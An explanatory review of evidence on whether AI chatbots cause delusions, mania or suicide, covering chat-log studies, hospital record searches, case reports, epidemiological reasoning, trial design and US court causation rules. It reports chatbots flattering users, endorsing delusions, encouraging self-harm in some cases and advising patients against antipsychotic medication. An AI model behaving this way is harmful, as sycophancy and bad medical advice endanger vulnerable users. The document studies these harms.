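Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

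The study had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Such users might have received just as much flattery, in which case flattery alone would not explain why these 19 users became delusional.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from what appear to be the same 19 people to study who influenced whom. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, which 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' did. They then modelled how earlier messages affected the chance that a later one would do so. For a user's message, the model is:

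log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + (weight × influence of the user's earlier messages) + (weight × influence of the chatbot's earlier messages)

The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Each message that endorses a delusion adds to the influence, which then fades with every turn. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages.

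| Influence | Weight | Half-life of one message's influence, in turns | Average contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's reply, but the effect fades quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker at first but lasts longer. On average, the largest contribution is from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones (1.09, or roughly tripled odds). Once a chatbot has endorsed a delusion, it tends to keep doing so, and its consistency with its earlier replies may therefore be as much of a problem as its agreement with the user.

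Mehta and colleagues also tested a version of the model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, and it fitted the data much worse (likelihood-ratio statistic 2,988, p < 0.001). A chatbot's recent messages therefore help predict what the user will write next, even after the model accounts for what the user wrote before.

Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it does not establish that one causes the other. If a user and a chatbot spend an hour on a cosmic prophecy and then turn to a shopping list, both will stop endorsing delusions because the subject has changed. The labelling may also have strengthened the association. The labelling model was given the three preceding messages, so after a delusional reply from the chatbot it may have been more likely to label an ambiguous "yes, exactly" from the user as delusional. Human raters judged that about a third of the user messages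 it labelled as delusional were not.

The effects are also short-lived. A single chatbot message loses more than half of its influence on the user within one turn, although frequent messages can keep the total influence high. The model describes only how delusional statements persist within a conversation, so it does not show whether the user still believed them the next day.

### Evidence from hospital records

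Medical records include people who never contacted a support group or a journalist. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for AI-related keywords in notes from December 2022 to April 2026, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes.

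In 28 patients, chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. Another 28, like Victor, had delusions that involved AI but no documented chatbot use. A further 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes.

The 28 patients with AI-associated psychosis make up 0.013% of the 215,712 patients. This percentage is not a chatbot user's risk of psychosis, because nobody knows how many of the patients used chatbots. It also isn't the proportion of psychotic patients affected, because the total includes patients with other conditions.

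Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients who had used AI for ordinary purposes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable to chatbots early in a psychotic illness. Another possible explanation is that clinicians take a fuller history from a new patient and so hear more about chatbots.

Using the typology, the researchers rated the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in 6 and a catalyst in 3. One case fitted none of the roles. They rated no chatbot as a coauthor, perhaps because doctors' notes seldom record conversations in enough detail. Catalysts could be rare even though many patients were in a first psychotic episode, because such an episode need not be a person's first mental illness. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric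 hospital, including at least five of those in a first psychotic episode.

In Denmark, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings of both. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. For 11 of them, the possible harm involved delusions. Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard's view that the 38 are "the tip of the iceberg", but acknowledges that the study does not show a direct causal link.

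He is probably right that record searches miss many cases. A search can find a patient only if the patient mentions the chatbot or is asked about it, and the clinician then records it using one of the search terms. The Danish clinicians did not ask systematically, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Replika or Gemini. If chatbots had worsened the delusions of 200 patients, and clinicians learned of 30% of these cases, recorded half of those and used a search term in 80% of the notes, the search would find 24.

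Patients may also hide their chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis who had improved little after six weeks on an antipsychotic drug. His parents had noticed that he was increasingly secretive. A peer-support worker who had gained his trust found out that the patient was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. It had agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. If the worker had not found this out, his notes might have recorded only that the drug had failed. Kahlon and colleagues add that some patients admit to using a chatbot but do not reveal what they told it.

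This patient already had delusions when treatment began, so Noah's most likely contribution was to keep him from recovering. He improved over about three months, after he had switched to long-acting injections and cut down his chatbot use. Because he made both changes together, it is unclear how much each one helped. His care plan also included deleting his chat history, which may have been sensible treatment but would have destroyed the best evidence for a lawsuit.

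Record searches can also count too many cases, because a clinician who has read about AI psychosis may be quicker to blame a chatbot. Østergaard attributes part of the rise in Danish cases to greater awareness among staff. Greater awareness and growing chatbot use may also partly explain why 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024.

### Reports from users and families

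People who report harm to a support group can describe effects that their doctors never recorded. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 responses to an online form run by the Human Line Project. Users wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. The lead researchers work at King's College London.

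Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that 102 of the responses described delusions. The most common theme was that AI is conscious. In 50 of these responses, the chatbot had reportedly validated the user's beliefs. In the other 52, the chatbot may have challenged those beliefs, or the respondent may not have mentioned what it said.

The raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 both for whether a response described delusions and for whether the chatbot had validated the beliefs. They worked from short accounts written afterwards and could not question anyone or check a diagnosis.

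The form's questions also affected the results. The version for families and friends asked directly whether the person had become isolated, and isolation was 54 percentage points more common in their reports than in users' own. It did not ask about sleep or earlier psychiatric diagnoses, so the overall figures for both are probably too low. Of all responses, 16% mentioned lost sleep and 32% mentioned a previous diagnosis (55% of users' own reports and 9% of those by other people).

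Among people who gave a date for the harm, it most often began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update and introduced memory across chats. However, chatbot use was also increasing, and the form opened in August 2025, when those months were the most recent.

The King's study is best read as a safety signal, as the researchers suggest. It does not independently confirm the Stanford findings, because both teams recruited through the same support group and some people may appear in both studies. Each side in a lawsuit could also question the King's study's independence, because the support group's chief executive is a co-author and two of the King's researchers have OpenAI funding for other work.

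### Drugs, fever and lost sleep

Case reports contain medical detail that surveys and keyword searches lack, but doctors tend to publish unusual cases. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a London man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. After taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, he slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length to GPT-4o about his "spiritual awakening".

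The chatbot gave him some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But it also suggested that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness", played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic. He refused the drug in the emergency department, citing a chatbot's advice. Doctors then detained him under the Mental Health Act.

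His blood tests were normal. Doctors did not scan his brain, because he had no neurological signs and his symptoms had followed heavy drug use. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. He improved in hospital under a care plan that banned ChatGPT, but he was also sleeping again and taking olanzapine. The evidence that the chatbot affected his treatment is stronger than the evidence that it caused his mania, because he gave its advice as a reason at the time.

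*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had a slight fever and a fast heartbeat, and she heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Fever with confusion can be a sign of brain inflammation, but extensive tests found no underlying physical disease. Aquilina thinks the girl probably had a virus. The girl had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks.

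When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages she had sent a chatbot over the previous three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to it.

Her manic symptoms cleared within three weeks of treatment. About two months after she first went to hospital, she had a depressive episode and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Mood disorders also ran in her family. She might therefore have become ill at some point even without a chatbot, but months of late nights could have brought the illness on earlier.

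These patients had other plausible causes of psychosis or mania. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes another such patient, a 41-year-old man who used AI frequently at work and had a history of psychosis related to anabolic steroids and cannabis. Such cases can show what a chatbot contributed to a delusion, but they cannot separate its effect on the illness from the effects of drugs, sleep loss or family history.

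### Would the delusions have arisen anyway?

Some researchers suspect that chatbots often supply only the content of delusions that would have arisen anyway. A psychiatric paper from 1919 described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them, in some cases through invisible wires. Later patients believed that they were receiving special messages from the radio or television. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, see chatbots as the latest technology to feature in delusions and "AI psychosis" as a modern form of a familiar illness. On this view, delusions about chatbots could become more common without more people becoming psychotic.

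The relapse of Pierre and colleagues' patient three months after she left hospital offers some support for this view. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic, restarted her stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. ChatGPT had moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", but her delusion about her brother returned largely without the chatbot's encouragement. She could therefore become psychotic without a flattering chatbot, but her first episode might still have depended on one, since the earlier conversations may have helped to create the delusion that came back.

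Many cases are first episodes, which is one reply to the sceptics. First episodes made up 61% of the Vanderbilt cases, and the King's raters suspected a new mental illness in 45% of their reports. The problem is therefore not confined to people with long-standing psychosis, but this is weak evidence of causation. Everyone who develops a psychotic illness has a first episode, often in their late teens or twenties, when they may well be using chatbots anyway.

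A better reply is that chatbots have been documented reinforcing delusions. Unlike a television, a chatbot can answer a user's questions and tell him that his doctors have misunderstood him. Pierre and colleagues concluded from their patient's logs that the chatbot had helped to form her delusions and was not just their subject. Carlbring and Andersson also accept that interactivity may change the risk, because chatbots often go along with delusions, which clinicians learn not to do.

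Even so, no one can tell from a log what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, so arguing with the patient about her brother might not have helped. Urging her to sleep and call a friend might have helped more. The researchers considered it unethical to test this with an experiment that risked provoking such episodes.

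Many psychiatrists take a position in between. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, treat the chatbot as a source of stress that acts on an existing vulnerability. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist not involved in the 26-year-old's case, thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. The Vanderbilt ratings are consistent with this view. The raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases and a catalyst in 3, although they had to infer its role from doctors' notes.

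A chatbot's replies can also do harm when the illness would have arisen anyway. The London patient would probably have become manic without a chatbot, but the chatbot advised him against olanzapine and suggested ways to publicise his revelations, which a television would not have done. A claimant who cannot prove that a chatbot caused a psychosis may still be able to prove that it delayed treatment or led to a ruinous decision.

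## Whether chatbots can cause psychological injury at all

Doctors could read what a chatbot had told the London patient about olanzapine, but his log cannot show whether chatbots cause illness in people who would otherwise have stayed well. That is a question of general causation, meaning whether an exposure can cause a given injury at all. Researchers answer it by comparing groups, and American courts usually want an answer before they consider whether the exposure injured a particular claimant.

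*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, illustrates this with smoking. Studies in the 1950s found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. They helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer, but they could not show which smokers with the disease would have developed it anyway.

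The claim that chatbots can cause psychological injury would be true even if they injured only one user in 100,000 and were not the only cause. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) criticises the phrase "AI-induced psychosis" because causation in psychiatry is never so simple, and even psychosis after drug use seems to depend partly on predisposition. This is a good reason to avoid the phrase, but it doesn't rule out general causation, because something can cause harm even if it harms only predisposed people, as peanuts do to people with an allergy.

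The claim also has to be specific enough to test. "Chatbots cause mental illness" is too broad, but researchers could test whether months of nightly conversation with a sycophantic model raise the risk of a first manic episode. A positive result for GPT-4o might not apply to its successors.

### Coincidence, confounding and reverse causation

Many people will become ill while using a chatbot because so many people use one. WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide that year. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives an age-adjusted rate of 8.9 per 100,000 people. At 9 per 100,000, about 108,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect.

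This calculation assumes that the 1.2 billion are separate people, that their number stays constant through the year, and that they have the same suicide rate as the world's population. The last assumption is the weakest, because users differ from the world's population in age, country and income. If their rate were 6 or 12 per 100,000, the expected number of suicides would be 72,000 or 144,000.

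That uncertainty would hide a substantial effect. If chatbots raised the rate by 5%, they would cause 5,400 additional deaths a year. A total of 108,000 varies by chance by only about 650 either way, so the increase would be obvious if anyone knew the expected number precisely. Nobody does, so an increase of that size could go unnoticed, as could an equal decrease. The four suicides among the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed therefore cannot show whether the rate has changed.

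Confounding, unlike coincidence, can explain a higher rate of illness among heavy users than among light users. Suppose that half of heavy users have had depression before, compared with a tenth of light users. Over the next year, 20% of people with a history of depression and 5% of people without one become depressed, however much they use chatbots. Depression would then affect 12.5% of heavy users and 6.5% of light users, an almost twofold difference that chatbots did not cause.

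Researchers can correct for this by comparing heavy and light users with the same history, if they recorded it. Sleep is harder to correct for. Insomnia that began before the first chat may be a confounder, but if the chatbot kept the user awake, the lost sleep is part of how it did harm, and adjusting for sleep would hide some of the effect.

In reverse causation, the illness leads to the chatbot use. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* linked daily AI use with 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, but the survey measured both at the same time, so depressed people may have turned to AI because they were awake at night or had nobody to talk to.

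Psychosis poses the same problem over a longer period, because people often withdraw and sleep badly for months before anyone diagnoses it. A chat log that starts three months before a hospital admission may still miss the start of the illness. Any of the three alternatives could apply to Martin, the surveyor with the energy theory, who had lost his father two months before his first chat and may already have been manic.

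### Bradford Hill's viewpoints

Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician who helped link smoking to lung cancer, proposed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) refused to lay down hard-and-fast rules and treated none of the nine as essential, though lawyers often call them criteria.

Hill began with the strength of the association. Heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 20 to 30 times the rate of non-smokers, and any confounder capable of producing such a difference would have been easy to spot. The 30% increase in the odds of depression among daily AI users is small enough for ordinary confounding to explain. Researchers have no reliable relative risk for psychosis or suicide. Hill also warned against dismissing weak associations, since few people who carry the meningococcus bacterium develop the meningitis it causes.

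Consistency means that different researchers in different places keep finding the same thing. Doctors in Tennessee, Denmark and London have all described delusions that seemed to worsen during chatbot use. But these studies share a weakness, because they started with patients and looked back for chatbot use. Hill gave more weight to similar results from quite different methods.

An association is specific if the exposure goes with one kind of harm and not others. At a Welsh nickel refinery, the excess of lung and nasal cancer occurred only among men who worked in the chemical processes. Reports about chatbots lack this specificity, because users and their families describe delusions, mania, depression, dependence and suicide. Grandiose delusions were 1.7 times as common as persecutory ones in the reports to Morrin and colleagues, whereas persecutory delusions are usually the most common kind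 in psychosis. Flattery by the chatbot could explain that pattern, but a chatbot can shape the content of a delusion without causing the illness.

On temporality, Hill asked whether the supposed cause came before the effect. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI twice, about a year apart. People who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey had lower well-being. But after adjusting for earlier well-being and current use, the researchers found no direct association between use at the first survey and well-being at the second. The association is therefore between use and well-being measured at the same time, so it is unclear which came first.

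A biological gradient, or dose-response relationship, means that more exposure brings more harm. The dose is hard to define for chatbots, because hours per day, months of use and the degree of sycophancy could all matter. Heavier users did worse in the MIT and OpenAI trial, but they chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavier use may not have caused the difference. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to give up AI assistants in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. People who had held a ChatGPT account longer benefited more, but the benefit was unrelated to hours of daily use.

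It is plausible that chatbots can cause psychological injury. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe how sycophancy could act on an existing vulnerability, and psychiatrists already know that lost sleep can trigger mania. Hill would not have insisted on a mechanism, because what seems plausible depends on current knowledge. People can also easily invent plausible mechanisms for effects that turn out not to exist.

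Coherence means that a causal claim should not conflict with what is known about the disease. Chatbots could cause psychosis without a noticeable rise in the national rate, though a company might argue that the rate should have risen since 2022 if they did. If half a country's adults used chatbots and their risk rose by 10%, the national rate would rise by only 5%. *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* reported that the rate in part of south-east London had risen by 28% in about a decade, long before ChatGPT. Changes of that size could easily hide a 5% rise.

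Hill thought that experiments could provide the strongest support for causation, especially when people remove a suspected cause and see whether the harm declines. Zhao and colleagues did this with 625 American ChatGPT users who agreed to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned each person to stop for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to make a typical member less lonely than about 54% of the other group. The two-week group also saw others in person more often. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness remained.

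The trial is good evidence that ordinary AI use can make people slightly lonelier, but loneliness is not an injury. It found no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being. Participants knew which group they were in, and most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. People unwilling to give up ChatGPT for $40 a week could not take part, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

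The last viewpoint is analogy. Cannabis is one comparison because it seems to bring on psychosis mainly in susceptible people, but it acts chemically and chatbots don't. Folie à deux, or shared delusion, is closer to the chatbot case because the belief spreads through words alone, but the evidence for it is mostly case reports.

Hill meant all nine viewpoints to help decide whether any other explanation is as likely as cause and effect. Causation is the better explanation for a small effect on loneliness, because of the randomised comparison. It is also a natural reading of some logs in which an existing delusion became more elaborate with the chatbot's encouragement. But confounding and reverse causation still explain the evidence on psychosis, lasting depression and suicide in people who would otherwise have stayed well at least as well as causation does.

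### Why trials cannot settle rare outcomes

A randomised trial deals with confounding and reverse causation because chance decides who gets the chatbot. But it can detect an effect only if enough participants become ill. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled many studies and estimated 26.6 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). The rate varied greatly between places, so rounding to 25 is reasonable.

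The number of person-years needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ is the rate with the chatbot and r₂ the rate without it. The constant 7.85 comes from the conventional 5% significance threshold and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If chatbots doubled the rate from 25 to 50 per 100,000, then n = 7.85 × 0.00075 ÷ 0.00025², or about 94,000 person-years in each group.

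The same formula gives very different answers for other outcomes. The depression rate in this table is only an illustration.

| Outcome | Assumed yearly rate without chatbots | Person-years per group to detect a doubling | To detect a 50% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| New depression | 5,000 per 100,000 | 470 | 1,570 |
| First-episode psychosis | 25 per 100,000 | 94,000 | 314,000 |
| Suicide | 9 per 100,000 | 262,000 | 872,000 |

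The 981 people who completed the four-week MIT and OpenAI trial contributed about 75 person-years. At the ordinary rate, researchers could expect 0.02 first episodes of psychosis among them, or one case in about fifty such trials. If a trial of that size found no cases, the result would still be statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 4,000 per 100,000 person-years, 160 times the ordinary rate, so a company cannot fairly cite such a trial as evidence that its chatbot does not cause psychosis.

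Studying people at high risk of psychosis would require far fewer participants, but it would be wrong to give them a chatbot suspected of making people ill. Green and colleagues note that researchers can instead randomise people to stop an exposure, as in trials of help with quitting smoking. A similar trial could give some users a less sycophantic version of the chatbot they already use.

An AI company might be able to run a trial that no university could. A four-week trial would need about 2.4 million people to reach 188,000 person-years across its two groups, which is 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The company would still need medical records it does not hold to find out who became ill. Four weeks may also be too short for people to become ill and see a doctor.

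### Average benefit and harm to a few

Trials can measure common outcomes, and some results favour chatbots. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, then gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores on the PHQ-9 questionnaire fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it.

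That is a substantial difference, though people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which can exaggerate a treatment's benefit. Therabot also differed from the products in the lawsuits because clinicians helped write its training material and staff read the conversations. Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and stepped in 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. The trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, so it offers no evidence about the users who may be most at risk.

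A large average benefit can coexist with serious harm to a few people. If 95 people out of 100 improve by 4 points and the other 5 get worse by 10, the group still improves by 3.3 points on average. Rarer harm may not appear at all. If Therabot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a group of 106 users would have a 90% chance of containing no such case.

In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in the Chinese city of Guangzhou, people who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human contacts. But among those users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. Because people were surveyed only once, loneliness may have led to dependence rather than the other way round.

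In 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration pooled 24 trials of antidepressants involving about 4,400 children and adolescents. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in about 4% of those taking an antidepressant and 2% of those taking a placebo, and nobody died by suicide. No single trial had been large enough to make the risk clear. Researchers could pool chatbot trials in the same way, but only if the trials recorded serious harms consistently, not just average scores.

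### Designs that could work

For rarer outcomes, most evidence will have to come from observation. A cohort study follows people with different levels of chatbot use and counts how many in each group become ill. Ideally, volunteers would let researchers link their chatbot records to their medical records, which would avoid the dropout that affects surveys. Only 439 of the 1,182 people in the Character.AI study answered a year later, and those who didn't may have been doing better or worse than those who did.

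Research on drugs offers a model for chatbot studies. *Hospital-based care for hallucinogens and risk of mania and bipolar disorder* compared people who had needed hospital care involving hallucinogens with people who had needed it for other reasons, and with people whose visit involved cannabis. The analysis was repeated without people who had recently had hospital care for depression, because depression may be the first sign of bipolar disorder. A chatbot study could compare heavy chatbot users with heavy gamers, who may also be awake at night. Its main weakness would be confounding, since no comparison group will match heavy chatbot users in every way. It would also need tens of thousands of heavy users.

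A case-control study can be much smaller. Researchers recruit people with a first episode of psychosis and similar people without one, then compare their earlier chatbot use. If 10% of the healthy group had been heavy users and heavy use doubled the odds of psychosis, about 280 people in each group would be enough to detect the effect. Research on cannabis has used this approach. *The Role of Social Deprivation and Cannabis Use* draws on a European project that recorded first episodes in thousands of people. In a 2019 analysis from the same project, Di Forti and colleagues found that daily cannabis users had about three times the odds of a psychotic disorder.

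Case-control studies can be biased by faulty recall and by badly chosen comparison groups. Patients who have read about AI psychosis may search their past for chatbot use more thoroughly than healthy people do. Conversation logs would reduce this bias, and could also show how much someone used a chatbot before the first symptoms. Hill gave an example of a badly chosen comparison group, in which researchers asked patients with perforated ulcers about recent domestic crises and compared them with patients having hernia operations. Someone whose wife has just left can postpone a hernia operation but not treatment for a perforated ulcer, so the hernia patients would report fewer crises even if crises did not cause ulcers.

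The self-controlled case series, which the statistician Paddy Farrington devised in 1995 to study vaccine safety, includes only people who became ill. It compares different periods in each person's life, so it needs no healthy comparison group. Suppose 200 patients each used a chatbot heavily for 10 weeks of a year. If 60 became ill during those weeks and 140 during the other 42, the weekly rate was 6 in the heavy weeks and about 3.3 in the rest, or 1.8 times as high. Genes, childhood and personality cannot explain the difference, because the method compares each patient with themselves. But a bereavement in the same month could, and so could the illness itself. If early mania makes people write all night, heavy weeks will come just before diagnosis even when the chatbot is harmless. The standard method also needs changes to study suicide, because death ends observation.

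Natural experiments use a change that users did not choose, such as a new model. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to increase in May 2024, shortly after the release of GPT-4o. The timing suggests that the new model may have caused the increase, but OpenAI also made GPT-4o available to free users, so the people posting may have changed as well.

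Researchers could study illness by comparing psychiatric emergency visits before and after a chatbot update. *Changes in youth public psychiatric service utilization during the COVID-19 pandemic* used this method, called an interrupted time series, to study Italy's first lockdown. Weekly visits and admissions fell from 10.67 to 4.05 per 100,000 people. This doesn't necessarily mean that fewer young people were ill, because many people avoided hospitals at the time.

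Chatbot updates would usually have a much smaller effect than a lockdown. In a country of 100 million adults, half of whom use a chatbot, an update that doubled users' risk of psychosis for five days, about as long as the sycophantic GPT-4o update lasted, would cause about 170 additional cases. If those patients reached hospital over ten weeks, they would add 17 cases a week to the usual 480, and researchers could easily miss the increase in a time series. Researchers would be much more likely to detect an effect if a company released an update to a random half of its users several months before the rest.

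*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used Reddit posts instead of medical records. It matched users who had taken up companion chatbots with similar users who had not, then compared how each group's posts changed, a method called difference-in-differences. The results were mixed, but included more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts among companion users. Matching can only account for what people reveal in their posts, so an unmentioned divorce could still explain such a change.

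### How courts screen the science

In American courts, a judge decides whether an expert's opinion is sound enough for a jury to hear. The leading case is *Daubert v Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families claimed that a morning-sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. The US Supreme Court held that federal judges must check whether scientific testimony is reliable and relevant. They can consider whether the theory is testable and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it.

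Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the test. The current wording, in U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), requires the side calling the expert to show that each of these is more likely than not:

- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
- The testimony has a basis in sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
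- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The "more likely than not" wording comes from an amendment of 1 December 2023 that took six years to prepare (Capra 2024, *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*). The law firm Rumberger's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702* describes the amendment as reinforcing a standard that courts had often applied inconsistently or incorrectly. The judge must find that the expert's method is probably reliable, but does not have to decide whether the expert is probably right.

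A judge can also exclude an opinion that goes too far beyond its evidence. In *General Electric v Joiner* (1997), experts blamed an electrician's lung cancer partly on industrial chemicals, relying on studies of infant mice given massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of their testimony because the gap between the data and the opinion was too great.

Federal courts disagree about whether to admit expert testimony on causation when population studies are lacking. In several cases, women who had strokes after childbirth blamed Parlodel, a drug that stops milk production. Their experts relied largely on case reports, animal studies and a plausible mechanism, much as an expert on chatbots might today. In *Glastetter v Novartis* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude such testimony. In *Brasher v Sandoz* (2001), a federal judge in Alabama admitted it, reasoning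 that population studies are the best evidence of general causation but not the only scientific basis for it.

California, where several of the largest AI companies are based, has its own rule for expert opinions in its state courts. In *Sargon Enterprises v University of Southern California* (2012), a small dental implant company claimed that a university's breach of contract had caused it to lose between about $200 million and more than $1 billion in profits. Its expert had compared it with the world's largest implant makers, although its best annual profit was about $100,000. The state's Supreme Court held that judges must exclude opinions that are speculative, rely on unsuitable material, or do not follow from the material they cite. But judges must not choose between competing opinions that each have a reasonable basis. Courts have applied *Sargon* to experts in the litigation over social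 media and young people's mental health.

Under either rule, an expert's chances depend on how much the expert claims. A psychiatrist who testifies that a sycophantic chatbot can strengthen an existing delusion can point to logs, clinical experience and a plausible mechanism. One who says that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people has far less support, because the log studies had no comparison group and the hospital studies could not establish cause. The same rules apply to a company's witnesses, so an expert who says that chatbots cannot cause psychosis would need better evidence than four-week trials in which no cases would have been expected anyway.

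## Whether a chatbot caused one person's injury

Individual causation means that an exposure caused a particular person's injury. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) uses the example of Ann, who has a headache, to explain why this is hard to prove. Before she takes an aspirin, she can learn from a good trial how likely it is to help. If she takes it and the headache goes away, she can't learn for certain from any trial whether the aspirin cured it, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A court deciding whether a chatbot made someone ill has the same difficulty.

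### The legal tests

Courts usually start by asking whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's wrong, which is called the but-for test. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a hospital doctor sent away a vomiting night watchman without examining him, and the man died of arsenic poisoning. The doctor had been careless, but the watchman's widow lost because treatment would probably have come too late.

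Whether a chatbot caused an injury depends on what the court assumes would have happened without the wrong. Dawid and colleagues point out that if Ann had not taken two aspirins, she might have taken none, or three, or a different painkiller. In a chatbot case, the right comparison is usually with the same product without the carelessness or defect, not with a life without chatbots. Suppose a man became manic because he sat up every night talking to a sycophantic chatbot. If he would have sat up just as late with one that disagreed with him, the sycophancy did not make him ill. He would have to argue instead that the company should have interrupted such long sessions.

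California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a model jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, defines this as something that, in a reasonable person's view, played a part in the harm. A remote or trivial factor is not enough, but the conduct need not be the only cause. An optional sentence in the instruction adds the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Under *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor. A chatbot company therefore could not win just by proving that cannabis also contributed.

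The but-for test gives an absurd result when either of two causes would have been enough alone. Green and colleagues' chapter in the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011) describes two fires that burn down a house at the same time. Neither fire was necessary, so under the test each person who lit one could escape liability by blaming the other. Courts generally make an exception and hold both responsible. The exception is harder to apply to illness, because an expert can only estimate how likely each exposure was to have caused it alone.

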